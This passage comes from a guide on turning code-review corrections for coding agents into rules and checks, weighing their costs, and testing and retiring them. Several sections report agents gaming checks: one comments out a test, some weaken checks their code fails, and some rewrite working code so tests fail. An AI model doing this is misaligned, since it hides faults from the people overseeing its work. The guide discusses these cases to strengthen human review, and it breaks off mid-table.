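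3. Record the reason with the decision. "Rejected: most spaces have fewer than ten members, so initials identify people as surely as names do" is enough. Whoever handles the next case can see whether the fact still applies. If the team keeps these notes, it can also look back at which overrides turned out well. The bail study suggests that this varies a great deal from one person to another.

4. Ask a second person when values differ. One reviewer may want managers to see who is active so that they can thank them, while another thinks members never agreed to be ranked. The size of the spaces won't settle that.

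The second person should form a view before hearing the first one's. In TASTE, researchers scored the proposals alone, then discussed them in pairs and revised their scores. After discussion, agreement with researchers outside the pair rose from 59% to 68% among judgements held with strong confidence, but fell from 53% to 49% across all levels of confidence, so discussion does not guarantee a better answer. The samples were small, and different judgements may have counted as confident before and after.

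When two reviewers disagree, discussion can show why. If one has misread the change, pointing that out settles the matter. If they expect different consequences, they may be able to test the feature in one chat space. If they still disagree about whether managers should see a ranking at all, the decision should go to the person responsible for the dashboard's use of members' data, along with both reviewers' reasons.

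## Turning repeated corrections into rules and checks

Most review comments are less contentious than one about members' initials. More often, everyone agrees with the comment and the agent fixes the code, but the next agent makes the same mistake because it never saw the comment. Turning the correction into a rule or an automated check can keep the mistake from recurring.

Engineers disagree about how soon a correction should become a rule or check. Böckeler recommends in *Harness engineering for coding agent users* that the instructions and checks be improved whenever a problem has occurred several times. Osmani (2026) argues in *Agent Harness Engineering* that every real mistake should become a rule. Rules take time to write and maintain, so the better policy depends on how often the mistake would otherwise return.

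### From a review comment to a check

On Böckeler's dashboard, three pages request data from the server for a chosen chat space and date range. Two of them used a shared function, but the agent wrote a separate version when it added the third. Suppose agents keep doing this as the dashboard grows, and a reviewer keeps sending the pages back. The reviewer can codify the correction in six steps.

1. Log the correction. One line is enough if it identifies the pull request, the fault, the fix and the time the correction took. The pull request will be useful later as a test case.

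2. Confirm that it recurs by counting log entries over a month or two. Memory is a poor guide here, and even Newman's interviewees and survey respondents gave different impressions of how often mistakes recur. A single mistake is enough if the next one could do serious harm.

3. Find the cause. The agent may never have read the convention. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026), agents working without prompting opened the project's policy file in only 3.5% of 347 runs. The agent may also have copied a bad example, in which case the reviewer should fix the old page before writing any rule.

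4. Choose the weakest form that works, meaning the cheapest one that restricts later work the least. This is often an instruction at first, and a check if agents ignore the instruction.

5. Write the rule together with cases it must catch and cases it must leave alone. Here the rule could be that no page may directly import the code that contacts the server. It must catch the third page as the agent first wrote it. It must leave alone the shared function, which needs that import, and the tests. One of Böckeler's real import rules has a similar exemption for test files.

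6. Try the rule on past work. The reviewer runs it on the existing code and on a few months of merged changes, then reads what it flags. Each flag is either a fault that everyone missed or a false alarm. Böckeler got a mix of important and irrelevant results every time she switched on a new set of rules.

Even a rule that looks obvious needs test cases. Osmani describes how to respond after accidentally merging a change in which the agent had commented out a test. The response includes a new instruction, an AI reviewer that blocks commented-out tests, and a script that searches each change for two commands that skip a test. But a commented-out test usually contains neither command, so the script would miss the mistake that prompted it. Running the script on the original pull request would have shown this within seconds. The instruction also bans commenting out tests but allows the agent to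 delete them.

### When codifying pays

Lawmakers face a similar choice between deciding in advance and deciding case by case. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992) compared the costs of the two approaches. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, sets out in advance what the law requires, while a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, leaves a court to decide afterwards.

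In code review, "this function is too complicated" is a standard, and a limit on the number of branches is a rule. Kaplow argued that rules take more effort to make than standards, because somebody has to work out the answer before any case arises. They take less effort to apply because the answer is already settled, and people can comply more easily when they know it beforehand. The extra effort is needed only once, while the benefits recur with every case, so rules tend to be better for situations that occur often.

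A repeated correction can become a rule only if the cases are alike. A reviewer may write "confusing name" 156 times a year about 156 different problems, and no single rule would prevent many of them. Rules can also cover too much or too little, which in a check leads to false alarms and misses. For example, a speed limit of 55 penalises someone driving safely at 60 on an empty road and permits driving at 50 in thick fog.

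Suppose a reviewer makes the same correction three times a week, or 156 times a year, and spends 10 minutes on each. A check would catch 85% of these cases. It would take 6 hours to write and 4 hours a year to maintain, and it would raise 40 false alarms a year at 5 minutes each. The table compares this with a correction that comes up only once a month. The number of false alarms is the same in both cases because it depends on how much sound code the check examines.

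| Hours in a year | 156 corrections | 12 corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Spent on corrections without the check | 26 | 2 |
| Saved by the check | 22.1 | 1.7 |
| Lost to false alarms | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Upkeep | 4 | 4 |
| Writing the check (first year only) | 6 | 6 |
| Net result in the first year | 8.8 saved | 11.6 lost |
| Net result in each later year | 14.8 saved | 5.6 lost |

With these figures, the check breaks even within the first year if the correction comes up at least 94 times. After that, the correction must come up 52 times a year, or once a week, to offset the check's false alarms and upkeep.

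Coding agents have made checks faster to write. In *Maintainability sensors for coding agents*, Böckeler says she would not have set up her import rules quickly without AI, because the tool's configuration language is hard to learn. If an agent cuts the writing time in the example from 6 hours to 1, the first-year threshold falls from 94 corrections to 59. The later threshold stays at 52 because writing a check faster doesn't reduce the time spent on false alarms or upkeep. A team that can generate checks in minutes may therefore be tempted to add many that take more time than they save.

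The calculation includes only the reviewer's time. A check may also catch faults the reviewer would have missed, and when a single miss would do serious damage, that can justify a rule that almost never fires. Osmani's policy of adding a rule after one mistake makes sense in those cases. For a style issue that comes up once a month, Böckeler's advice to wait seems better.

An instruction may be worth writing even for an infrequent correction. If it takes 15 minutes to write and agents follow it about half the time, it prevents about half of the 12 monthly corrections and saves a modest 45 minutes in the first year.

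### Four forms of one rule

A team could apply Böckeler's ban on sending user names to the browser in four ways. It could put the ban in the agents' instruction file. It could have a model review the code for violations, as Böckeler does on a schedule. It could write a deterministic test that loads every page with data about an invented member, then searches everything sent to the browser for that member's name. Or it could redesign the program to discard names as soon as it reads the staff records, so that the code serving the browser never receives them.

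| Form | Cost | Reliability | What it can express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Minutes to write, plus some of the agent's attention in every session | Agents ignore many instructions, often without anyone noticing | Almost anything a person can put into words |
| Model-run check | Minutes to write, plus a model's time on every run | Good at meaning, but results vary between runs | Questions of context and purpose |
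| Deterministic check | Minutes to days to write, and usually little to run | Same result every time, but blind to anything outside its pattern | Patterns in code, imports, file names and outputs |
| Redesign | Often days, plus any features that the new design prevents | Very high while the design stays in place | Only mistakes that depend on something the team can remove |

The test would pass a page that shows the initials "B.K." because it looks for the full name. A model might flag the initials on one run and miss them on another. The redesign prevents both failures, because the code serving the browser has no name to shorten. However, it would also make it harder to show names to some users if the team later had a good reason to.

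#### How far agents follow instructions

Writing an instruction usually takes the least effort, but *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) suggests that agents often fail to follow instructions. The study checked whether coding agents' changes complied with 2,053 instructions from the files the agents read. Agents followed 54.4% of the instructions in every relevant change, 37.3% in none, and 8.3% in only some. They followed instructions about testing less often than those about implementation details. Actual compliance is probably lower, because most of the scripts that checked it were lenient.

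These figures also don't show how much difference an instruction makes, since agents might have done some of the same things without it. The split between "always" and "never" still means a reviewer can learn a good deal about a new instruction from the next few changes it applies to. If the agent ignores it in all of them, the instruction probably needs to be rewritten or replaced with a check.

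*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) points out that an instruction file has no built-in way to confirm that the agent followed it, so a violation may go unnoticed unless a linter or another tool catches it.

*A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* found that every agent complied when told to run verification or add a disclosure, but agents did not reliably follow instructions to hold back or undo work they had done. Stronger models were no more reliable. For a rule such as "do not edit these files", a team would do better to start with a script that blocks the edit.

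Osmani recommends keeping the instruction file short because each added line makes the others count for less, and cites a company that keeps its file under 60 lines. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found that the median project's instructions run to 818 words, and a tenth of projects exceed 3,010. A team with many rules can also load each one only when it is relevant. The AI reviewer in *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) reads a short trigger for every rule and opens the full text of only those it judges relevant.

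#### Choosing between a model and a linter

*Checkstyle+* (2025) cites earlier research showing that traditional linters are generally more accurate and reliable than language models at enforcing code style. The models did better when a rule depended on context or meaning. This suggests using a deterministic check for any rule that depends only on a visible pattern, and a model for the rest.

Böckeler's experience fits this division. Her import rules could enforce the layers of her program, but only by checking imports, file names and folders. When the agent created folders outside the planned structure, she needed another rule requiring every new file to be in an approved folder. An AI review of the program's structure found login code inside the component that was only supposed to connect the other parts. If a user wasn't logged in, this code switched to made-up data. An import rule can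 detect misplaced code like this only if someone has already defined which imports are a sign of it.

A team can also combine the forms. Osmani uses an instruction, a script and an AI reviewer for the same mistake, so that each may catch what the others miss. This triples the number of things to keep consistent, which is hard to justify for a minor fault.

### OpenAI's agent-written codebase

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that relied heavily on codified corrections. The team started with an empty repository in late August 2025 and decided that people would write none of the code. Five months later, OpenAI's coding agent Codex had produced about a million lines, including tests and documentation, and engineers and agents had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. The team grew from three engineers to seven over that time. Engineers could review pull requests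 but didn't have to, and agents reviewed most changes.

The team turned review comments, refactoring changes and bugs users noticed into documentation or tools. If documentation didn't solve a problem, the team put the rule into code, usually as a linter or a test. Codex wrote these checks too.

The engineers first put all their guidance into one large instruction file. It left less room for the task and the code, and Codex sometimes missed important constraints or focused on the wrong ones. The file also went out of date, and its format made it hard to check automatically. They replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points Codex to more detailed documents elsewhere in the repository.

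The firmest rules cover the program's structure. Each business area has a fixed series of layers, and the checks reject code that depends on a layer in the wrong direction. Other rules cover file size, names and the format of log messages. The error messages explain how to fix the problem, as Böckeler's do. Within these limits, Codex has a lot of freedom. The team requires it to check the shape of incoming data, for example, but doesn't specify which library to use.

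Codex copied patterns already in the repository, including poor ones, so bad code spread. The team used to spend every Friday cleaning it up. For three engineers, that comes to about 24 hours a week, almost as much time as the 156 corrections in the earlier example take in a year. By Kaplow's reasoning, even rules that took several days to write would soon have saved more time than that.

The engineers then wrote what they call golden principles. One is to prefer shared utilities to new single-purpose helper functions. Another is not to guess at the shape of data. Codex regularly scans the repository for departures from these principles and opens small pull requests to correct them. Lopopolo says that most of these pull requests take a person less than a minute to review and are then merged automatically.

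This is OpenAI's own account of one internal product, built with its own coding agent, and it has no comparison group. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long, but gives no defect counts. The account also omits the hours spent on the rules, so readers can't tell how much of the Friday time the team saved overall. Lopopolo acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether such a codebase will stay coherent over several years.

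The arrangement may also suit this product better than others, because the product has two advantages that a hospital records system, for example, lacks. The team considers corrections easy to make, so it lets most changes merge without waiting. It also started with an empty repository, where it could impose strict layers from the beginning.

### Approving a check that an AI wrote

A reviewer who asks an agent to turn a correction into a check still has to decide whether to approve the result. *How Far Can LLMs Go in Generating Android Lint Checks* (Fakorede, Siddique and colleagues, 2026) presents LintBench, a test set that measures how often AI-written checks work. It contains 113 real checks from Android Lint, the standard linter for Android apps. For each one, an AI model received a plain-language description of the rule and had to write the check. The original developers' tests, which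 the model never saw, determined whether the model's check worked.

With prompts alone, the best of four models produced a working check for 65% of the rules in up to five attempts. Most failures came from code that didn't compile, often because the model had used parts of Android Lint that don't exist. The researchers then gave the models error messages, test failures, and relevant documentation. The best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, reached 85% within five calls, and the weakest reached 57%. Successful checks cost between $0.12 and $0.35 each.

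Across all the experiments with this feedback, 441 checks compiled but failed their tests. Of these, 87% missed problems. Nearly half of the 441 reported none of the problems they should have, and most of the others reported only some.

One of the rules warns against giving a secure random-number generator a fixed starting value, because that makes its output predictable. A generated check might flag the value when it appears as a number in the code but miss it when the programmer has stored the number under a name. Such a check would appear to work in a quick demonstration but miss many of the faults.

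This kind of failure is hard to notice in use because a check that never fires produces the same clean result as a program with no faults, and it passes every case it is supposed to leave alone. It can also make the check lose time overall. If the check in the earlier example caught only half of the corrections instead of 85%, it would lose about 20 minutes in its first year instead of saving nearly 9 hours.

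The person approving a generated check should therefore see it catch real faults, and the log of past corrections is a good source of them. The reviewer can give the agent some of the logged cases to work with and hold back ten others in which the fault appears in different ways. A check that catches half of such cases has about a one in 1,000 chance of catching all ten. But one that catches 85% still has about a one in five chance, so catching all ten doesn't show that a check would catch nearly every case.

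Withholding some cases from an agent also makes it harder for the agent to pass by writing code that recognises the examples. Fakorede and colleagues hid the source of their tests partly for this reason, and found no passing check that had simply copied the expected answers.

The wording of the rule also needs attention. While building LintBench, the researchers rejected 35 candidate checks, often because the description left out behaviour that the tests required. One description referred to naming rules in a separate document without stating them. Under the same conditions, models averaged 71.5% success on the final set but succeeded on only 12.1% of the rejected checks. If a generated check keeps failing, the reviewer should reread the description before asking for another attempt. Rules that cover more than one kind of file deserve extra testing, because the models did worse on them.

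The 85% figure could be too high or too low for an ordinary team. The models received failure messages from good tests that already existed, whereas a team with a new rule usually has to write its own. Those tests also didn't verify where a check reported the problem, and they caught only some false alarms. But the strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better than the four in the study. A reviewer still needs the test cases, because the average doesn't show whether a particular check works.

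### Ripple-down rules in pathology laboratories

Pathologists were turning their own corrections into rules decades before coding agents existed. In the 1980s, a program called Garvan ES1 added clinical comments to biochemistry reports to help family doctors interpret the results. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) recounts that it was one of the first medical expert systems in routine use, but that its rules were hard to maintain. Normally, a knowledge engineer interviewed the experts and translated their knowledge into rules. As the number of rules grew, it took more work to make sure that a new one didn't disturb the others.

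The people maintaining Garvan ES1 noticed that pathologists rarely explained how they had reached a conclusion. They interpreted a case and, if asked, pointed to the features that justified their interpretation. Ripple-down rules build on this habit. When a pathologist corrects a report, the system uses the reason for the correction only in the context where the pathologist gave it.

Suppose the system has a rule that a high level of thyroid-stimulating hormone suggests an underactive thyroid. A report arrives for a patient who already takes thyroid hormone, and the pathologist thinks the comment should say that the dose may be too low. The correction then works as follows:

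1. The pathologist rejects the system's comment and enters the right one.
2. The system retrieves the case that prompted the original rule, known as its cornerstone case.
3. The pathologist picks a feature that distinguishes the new patient from the old one, here the treatment with thyroid hormone.
4. The system adds an exception to the original rule and stores the new case as the exception's own cornerstone.

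From then on, the system tests the exception only when the original rule applies. It doesn't test the exception for a patient on thyroid hormone whose result is normal, and the earlier patient still gets the original comment. In the purest versions of the method, nobody edits or deletes a rule, and every correction is a new exception.

The first such system in routine use, PEIRS, appeared around 1990. In nine months, a staff pathologist added more than 950 rules and maintained them during normal duties, without programming. *Ripple down rules*, a paper by the system's developers, reports that building it had become a minor daily task of correcting wrong interpretations.

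LabWizard, a commercial successor from Pacific Knowledge Systems, had processed about 30 million patient reports by the time of Richards's review. Fourteen laboratories had used it to build about 100 sets of rules. Experts took about one minute on average to add a rule, even to a set of thousands. *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011) analysed the company's logs and found that experts kept adding rules for years and that a set's age and size didn't slow them down.

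If a rule takes one minute to write and spares the pathologist a two-minute comment, it saves time overall the first time it applies. Osmani's policy of making a rule after every mistake would be sensible if rules were that quick to write.

The method has drawbacks. A narrow exception fixes the mistake in only one place, so the expert may have to correct the same mistake again where a different rule leads to it. Studies found that experts usually arrived at a precise enough rule after two or three cases, and commercial versions can apply one correction in several places. The system may also be wrong about a case unlike any it has handled before. Researchers tried to catch such cases by having the system warn the pathologist when a value fell outside the range in earlier cases with the same conclusion.

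Most of the evidence on speed comes from the company that sells the system. It shows that rules were quick to add, but includes little about how often they were right. The method also spread beyond medicine to the online grocer Tesco.com, which used it to create hundreds of thousands of rules about its products.

Software teams are unlikely to be able to write a rule in one minute for most corrections. A laboratory report is a list of named values, so the pathologist only has to pick the value the correction depends on. Code has no such list, so someone has to work out how to describe the fault before a tool can look for it.

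Reviewers can still borrow the cornerstone case by storing the pull request that prompted a rule alongside it as a permanent test. They can also borrow the narrow exception: when the rule later flags sound code, such as an administration page that needs to contact the server in its own way, the reviewer can exempt that code and record why, leaving the rule in force everywhere else.

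## Testing, maintaining and retiring rules

A team that can write rules easily will soon have hundreds of them. Some will never catch anything, some will go out of date, and a few will make the work worse. To decide which to keep, the team must know what each rule contributes in use, which is hard to measure even with detailed logs. Most of the evidence on this comes from software development.

### What happened to 464 rules at one company

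Kleene is an AI code reviewer at GA technologies, a Japanese property-technology company. It turns people's comments on past pull requests into rules, and developers run it on their own changes before opening a pull request. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production*, written by the people who built Kleene, describes 65 days of its use, from July to September 2026.

A rule adds nothing if the AI reviewer would have made the same point anyway, so Kleene runs a reproduction test. The system restores the code to the version a person commented on, hides the comment and has a model review the change up to three times. Another model compares the results with the hidden comment. Kleene is designed to draft a rule only if none of the attempts raised the same issue. None did in 627 of the 974 comment threads with a recorded result.

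The AI reviewer is then given each draft rule and must use it to flag two examples, the original change and an invented one. If it misses the original, a model makes the rule more specific, and if it misses the invented one, the model makes the rule more general. The reviewer is supposed to flag both examples, so the process doesn't test for false alarms.

The researchers followed the 464 rules that had a chance to run, meaning someone used the rule-reading part of Kleene in the right repository while the rule was in place.

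| What happened at least once | Rules | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The rule had a chance to run | 464 | 100% |
| A comment named the rule as its basis | 259 | 56% |
| Kleene did not withhold such a comment | 195 | 42% |
| The log shows a code change after such a comment | 94 | 20% |

The largest drop came first, with 205 of the 464 rules never named in any comment. The situations those rules describe may never have come up. The AI reviewer may also have failed to open a relevant rule, or opened it and correctly decided that it didn't apply. Kleene doesn't log which rules the AI reviewer opens, so the researchers couldn't separate these explanations. Chance also accounts for some of the unnamed rules, since about 130 would have gone unmentioned even if every comment had named a rule at random from its repository.

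Kleene also withheld about half of the comments that named a rule. The AI reviewer shows a comment only if it concludes that the problem could cause trouble later and affects other people writing similar code, and that the argument would persuade the developer. The study didn't test whether the withheld comments should have been shown.

The researchers then tried to predict which rules would prove useful, using features such as a rule's length and whether it contained an example. The top-ranked half of the rules in each repository included 53.8% of those that later produced a comment Kleene didn't withhold. A random half would have included 49.2%, and the difference could be due to chance. So it seems better to put new rules on trial than to pick the good ones in advance.

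A trial of a rule helps only if someone ends it, which developers at GA technologies rarely did. By the end of the study, they had deleted 37 of the 544 rules the company had ever deployed, only one of them during the 65 days.

### Why a count of mentions is misleading

The easiest way to judge a rule is to count the comments that name it. To see what such a count includes, the researchers read all 103 comments that named any of 12 rules. They had chosen 24 of these to compare requests for changes with withheld comments. Of the other 79, 45 asked for no change.

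In 27 of those 45, the AI reviewer said that the rule applied but postponed the change or found that the code already met the rule's aim. For example, one of the 12 rules is about moving repeated logic into a shared definition. The AI reviewer commented that this rule applied but requested no change, because a note in the code and a linked issue already recorded the duplication. In another 17 of the 45, it said that the rule didn't apply.

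A rule that is mentioned often may change little code. One rule had 47 mentions, only 7 of which have a recorded code change. The researchers picked the 12 rules because each had both shown and withheld comments, so the proportions may differ for other rules.

Counting code changes is better, but it can still give a rule too much credit. Kleene sometimes makes the repair itself, without any developer having agreed with the comment. Of the 190 rule-based comments with a recorded change, 58 pointed to a line where another of Kleene's AI reviewers had also prompted a change in the same session, so those changes might have happened without the rule.

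Both counts also favour rules in busy repositories. Each of the 33 rules in one repository had 77 chances to run, while each of the 29 in another had five. A team should compare rules within a repository, or at least allow for the number of chances each one had.

### How a comment changes when it becomes a rule

A rule can also drift from the comment it came from. In the same 12 rules, the researchers identified 56 clauses that later comments cited as their reason. Only 2 were explicit in the original discussion, 38 added conditions or steps to something a person had written, and 16 had no source passage that the researchers could find. A model did this coding, and one researcher judged it sound for 11 of the 12 rules.

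In one case, a human reviewer suggested setting a minimum and maximum number of ids per request. The resulting rule included this suggestion and an explanation that, without a maximum, queries, loops and external calls multiply with the number of items, which can slow the system down or let an attacker overload it. Two months later, a developer added an error notification inside a loop over records. The AI reviewer cited the rule and objected that the code now made one external call per record, and according to the log, the problem was fixed.

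The later comment may well have been good advice, but the human reviewer had asked only for limits on a list of ids, and a model added the rest. Anyone who trusts the rule because they think an experienced colleague wrote it would be wrong about who wrote the added part.

Kleene's own tests are unlikely to reveal this drift. A model generates the invented example from the text of the rule, so if the rule no longer matches the comment, the example won't match it either. A person who compares the rule with the original discussion can see the difference in a minute or two.

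The original comment may be enough for a model to find most problems, without being rewritten as a rule. The researchers built 20 code changes around five rules and gave a model either no guidance, the original discussion or the finished rule. Of the ten changes with a problem to report, the model fully identified 3 with no guidance, 8 with the discussion and 10 with the rule. When given only a one-sentence comment asking a colleague to write "opportunity" in full, the model also flagged variables named "bk" and "phone_num".

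The rewritten rules may have helped more with exceptions. On five changes where the rule's written exception applied, the model wrongly requested a revision on four when given the original discussion and on two when given the rewritten rule. These samples are too small to show that either version is better, but the results suggest that a team should store the original discussion next to the rule and try both before adopting an elaborate rewriting process.

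### Limits on false alarms and ignored comments

*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes the explicit limits Google set for its static-analysis tools in the 2010s. Under the paper's definition, a warning is an "effective false positive" if developers see it and take no positive action. Correct warnings that nobody understands therefore count against a check, but not mistaken ones that lead someone to tidy the code.

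A check that stopped code from compiling had to produce no effective false positives, while a check that only commented during code review could have an effective false positive rate of up to 10%. According to a footnote, one of the paper's authors chose the 10% limit "somewhat arbitrarily", although it seemed to satisfy developers and matched the cutoff at other companies.

Each warning in Google's code review had a "Not useful" button, which filed a bug report with the team that owned the check. If the number of these clicks rose above 10% of the number of clicks on "Please fix", Google switched the check off until its owners improved it. In early 2018, people clicked "Not useful" about 250 times a day and "Please fix" more than 5,000 times. These counts probably understate how often developers found warnings unhelpful, since a developer who ignored a warning clicked neither button.

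Developers can complain about a correct rule because its message is unclear. One check counted the values passed to a text-formatting function, and about once a week someone reported that it was wrong. The check was right every time, because the developers had used placeholders that the function didn't accept. The complaints stopped after the team added to the message that the function accepted only one kind of placeholder.

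ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, measures separately whether its AI reviewer's comments are correct and whether developers use them. The reviewer had 219 rules when Sun, Xu and colleagues (2025) described it in *BitsAI-CR*. People grade a sample of its comments to find its precision, the share that are correct. The company also tracks the Outdated Rate, the share of comments seen by developers where someone later changed the flagged lines. Over 14 days, a rule should reach a precision of 65% and an Outdated Rate of 25%, give or take five percentage points on each.

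ByteDance considers dropping precise rules that developers ignore. One rule flags "magic numbers", which are unexplained numbers in code. In one case, the AI reviewer correctly flagged a 100 under the company's coding standards, but the developer disliked the comment. A team that measured only precision would count that comment as a success.

After ByteDance began removing weak rules for the programming language Go, the Outdated Rate rose from roughly 20% to 26.7% in about a month. The rate for human reviewers' comments was between 35% and 46%. Some of the increase came from the removal itself, because dropping the rules with the lowest rates raises the average even if developers treat the others exactly as before. The measure also counts edits unrelated to the comment.

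Google's 10% comes from clicks and ByteDance's 65% precision comes from graded samples, so the two aren't directly comparable. A reasonable approach for a new rule is to have it only post comments at first, watch what people do with them, and let it block changes only once it raises almost no false alarms.

Retiring a rule against a serious fault needs more caution. At ByteDance, comments about SQL injection, an attack that inserts unauthorized commands into a database query, had an Outdated Rate of only 11.5%. They made up less than 0.1% of all comments, so the figure may be unreliable. Even if it is accurate, the sensible response is to find out why developers ignore these comments, and probably to keep the rule.

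### How a rule set fails

A set of rules can cause problems even when each rule looks fine on its own. The table lists four common failures and what a reviewer is likely to notice.

| Failure | How it shows | First thing to try |
|---|---|---|
| Stale instructions | An agent reports that the instructions and the code disagree, or new code looks unlike the code around it | Correct or delete the line |
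| Conflicting rules | Two agents do the same job differently, or fixing one warning causes another | Decide which rule takes priority and write that down |
| Overload | Agents follow a smaller share of the rules, and nobody knows why some of them exist | Find the reasons, then prune |
| Obeying only the letter | Every check passes while something that nobody measures gets worse | Look at what got worse and change the limit |

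#### Stale instructions

In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested what coding agents do with an outdated instruction. They built 40 small projects in which the instruction file prescribed one convention and all the existing code used another. Two agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, then added a feature to each project.

The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but usually followed the file. Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

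Xu and Wu think this happens because the agent software presents the file to the model as an instruction and the code as the output of a tool. Developers train models to give tool output less authority than instructions so that text hidden in a web page can't take control of an agent.

Adding one sentence to the user's own instruction file raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2% to 91.4% and stopped the rewrites. The sentence instructed agents to follow the existing code when it conflicts with the documentation, and to report every conflict.

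However, the file was the outdated source in all 40 projects. If a team has adopted a new convention but hasn't converted its old code yet, the same sentence would presumably keep agents following the old one. The request to report disagreements is useful in both situations because it shows the team which lines to check.

Such lines seem to be common. Xu and Wu cite one study in which 73.8% of AI configuration files in company repositories had never changed since being added. In another, 23% of public repositories had instruction files that referred to code that no longer existed. Active projects have the problem too. After Supabase, a database company, moved its dashboard to version 19 of the React framework, one file of instructions for agents still listed version 18 for 13 days.

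Lopopolo's team at OpenAI had a single large instruction file that went out of date. The team now uses automated checks for outdated documents and broken links between them. An agent also regularly checks the documentation against the code and opens pull requests to correct it.

#### Conflicting rules

Many projects have a separate instruction file for each brand of coding agent. In *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026) compared 386 pairs of sections that covered the same topic in different files of one repository. In 16.1% of the pairs, an agent would act differently depending on which file it read. They found no pair whose instructions were impossible to follow together.

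Dawarich, an app that records its users' locations, has one file that tells agents to check JavaScript formatting with Prettier and another that requires a different tool, Biome. A reviewer might see only that the formatting keeps changing back and forth. Some differences are deliberate, since half of the pairs applied to different parts of the project. But the files often cover the same topics under different headings, so someone updating one can easily overlook the other.

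#### Overload

Rule sets grow because adding a rule is easier than removing one. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked 247,694 instructions in 1,867 repositories. On average, the number of instructions in a file more than tripled over the file's lifetime, and the median file ended with 39. The older an instruction was, the less likely anyone was to delete it. Chakrabarti estimates that about three quarters of instructions are never deleted individually.

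He argues that people forget why an instruction exists and are then afraid to remove it. Testing is a poor substitute for remembering the reason. Suppose two instructions both stop agents from saving passwords in the code. Removing either one alone has no effect, so each looks unnecessary, but removing both brings the mistake back. To rule out every problem of this kind in a file of 39 instructions, someone would have to test about 550 billion combinations.

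Most instructions that disappear are lost when someone rewrites the whole file. Among 52 files that Chakrabarti tracked through a rewrite, the median file lost 73% of its instructions and then grew faster than before.

Recording the reason next to each instruction seems to help keep the list short. In one experiment, AI agents maintained a list of instructions over 51 rounds, using vague reports of what had gone wrong. Without notes, they ended up with about three times as many instructions as the reference list, compared with 1.4% more when they noted why they had added each one. Both lists worked equally well.

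A small test on files from 11 real projects was a little more encouraging. After an agent with reconstructed notes removed 17% of the instructions, the share of requirements met rose from 42.1% to 44.2%, compared with 37.5% after the maintainers' own rewrites.

It is less clear how much a long file harms an agent's work. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* cites research from ETH Zurich in which instruction files tended to reduce success on tasks and raised costs by over 20%. Chakrabarti cites another study in which agents worked faster in repositories that had such a file. A team can check by running a few typical tasks with and without the file.

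Checks can overload an agent as well. In *Maintainability sensors for coding agents*, Böckeler worries that too many warnings could lead an agent to make repeated, needlessly elaborate rewrites.

#### Obeying only the letter

Böckeler's length limits are an example. Every function on her dashboard could be within its limit while the components passed each other ever longer lists of values, known as properties. Her linter also limited the number of arguments per function, but that didn't help because a React component receives all its properties in one argument.

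A programmer can do the same thing by splitting a long function at an arbitrary line. Many functions just below the limit are one sign of this. A reviewer can also watch a quantity that the rule doesn't cover, such as properties per component or files touched per change. For the dashboard, the team could relax the length limit in the browser code and show the reviewer the number of properties in each component.

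### Who may change a check

Anyone, including an agent, can reasonably propose a change to a check, but approval should be more restricted, because an agent whose code fails a check can get it through by weakening the check. Böckeler let her agent raise some limits slightly, which was workable because she looked at the exceptions herself. If nobody looks at the exceptions, a person should approve every change that makes a check more lenient.

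Tests need a human owner because they record what the program is supposed to do. Someone who changes an expected result changes what counts as correct, and should be able to say who wanted that. A person must also be responsible for the choice of threshold, because it determines how many false alarms reviewers handle and how many faults reach users. A line in a rule file affects every later session, so a careless edit can do more damage than a careless line of code.

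Many rule files have no obvious owner. Shanto and colleagues found ownership or contact information in 18.8% of instruction files, averaged across four formats. The typical file had one author and two recorded changes. When that author leaves, the team may lose the only person who knows what the rules are for.

Engineers throughout Google could write checks, and by 2018 people outside the central team had contributed 125 of the 146 analysers on the company's review platform. Each check had owners who received complaints about it. For new compiler checks, the team responsible fixed every existing violation before enabling the check, which probably discouraged trivial rules.

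Google let projects, but not individual developers, choose their checks. An earlier tool had allowed each developer to filter warnings, so colleagues saw different results for the same code. If one person ignored a rule about unused imports, those imports soon came back after everyone else had removed them.

An instruction alone can't enforce any of this, so a team should block the edits that agents must never make. When an agent proposes changes to the instruction file, the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends asking for a reason for every addition and removal. It suggests a review whenever two instructions conflict, the project's structure changes or someone has corrected the same rule twice.

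### A short retirement checklist

Chakrabarti recommends keeping a person in charge of deletions and excluding safety-related instructions from automatic pruning. Before retiring a rule, its owner can work through these steps:

1. Find the reason for the rule in its notes or in the original review comment. If the reason no longer holds, the rule can probably go.
2. Run the rule on the faulty change that prompted it and on some sound code. If a rule that never fires also misses the old fault, the problem is poor detection.
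3. Read a sample of its recent comments and see what people did about them. Don't rely on the number of mentions.
4. If people ignore correct warnings, try a clearer message or a narrower scope first.
5. Ask what one miss would cost, especially if the rule rarely fires.
6. Look for other rules that cover the same fault, and don't remove them all at once.
7. Delete the rule in its own pull request, with the reason and a date to check whether the mistake has returned. Keep the test cases so that someone can restore the rule quickly.

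## Validating the areas where a miss costs most

Where a missed fault would be serious, a person should review the work every time, even when every automated check has passed. Likewise, a rule that rarely fires may still be worth keeping if it guards against such a fault. It is better to choose the areas for human review in advance, because a reviewer with a full queue is tempted to treat each change as routine.

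### Drawing up the list

Four questions are usually enough to sort the high-cost areas from the rest.

| Question | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|
| How bad is the harm? | A chart shows the wrong week | Someone loses income, health or private data |
| Can anyone undo it? | The team restores yesterday's version | The program has erased the only copy |
| How many people does it affect? | The users of one internal page | Everyone who logs in |
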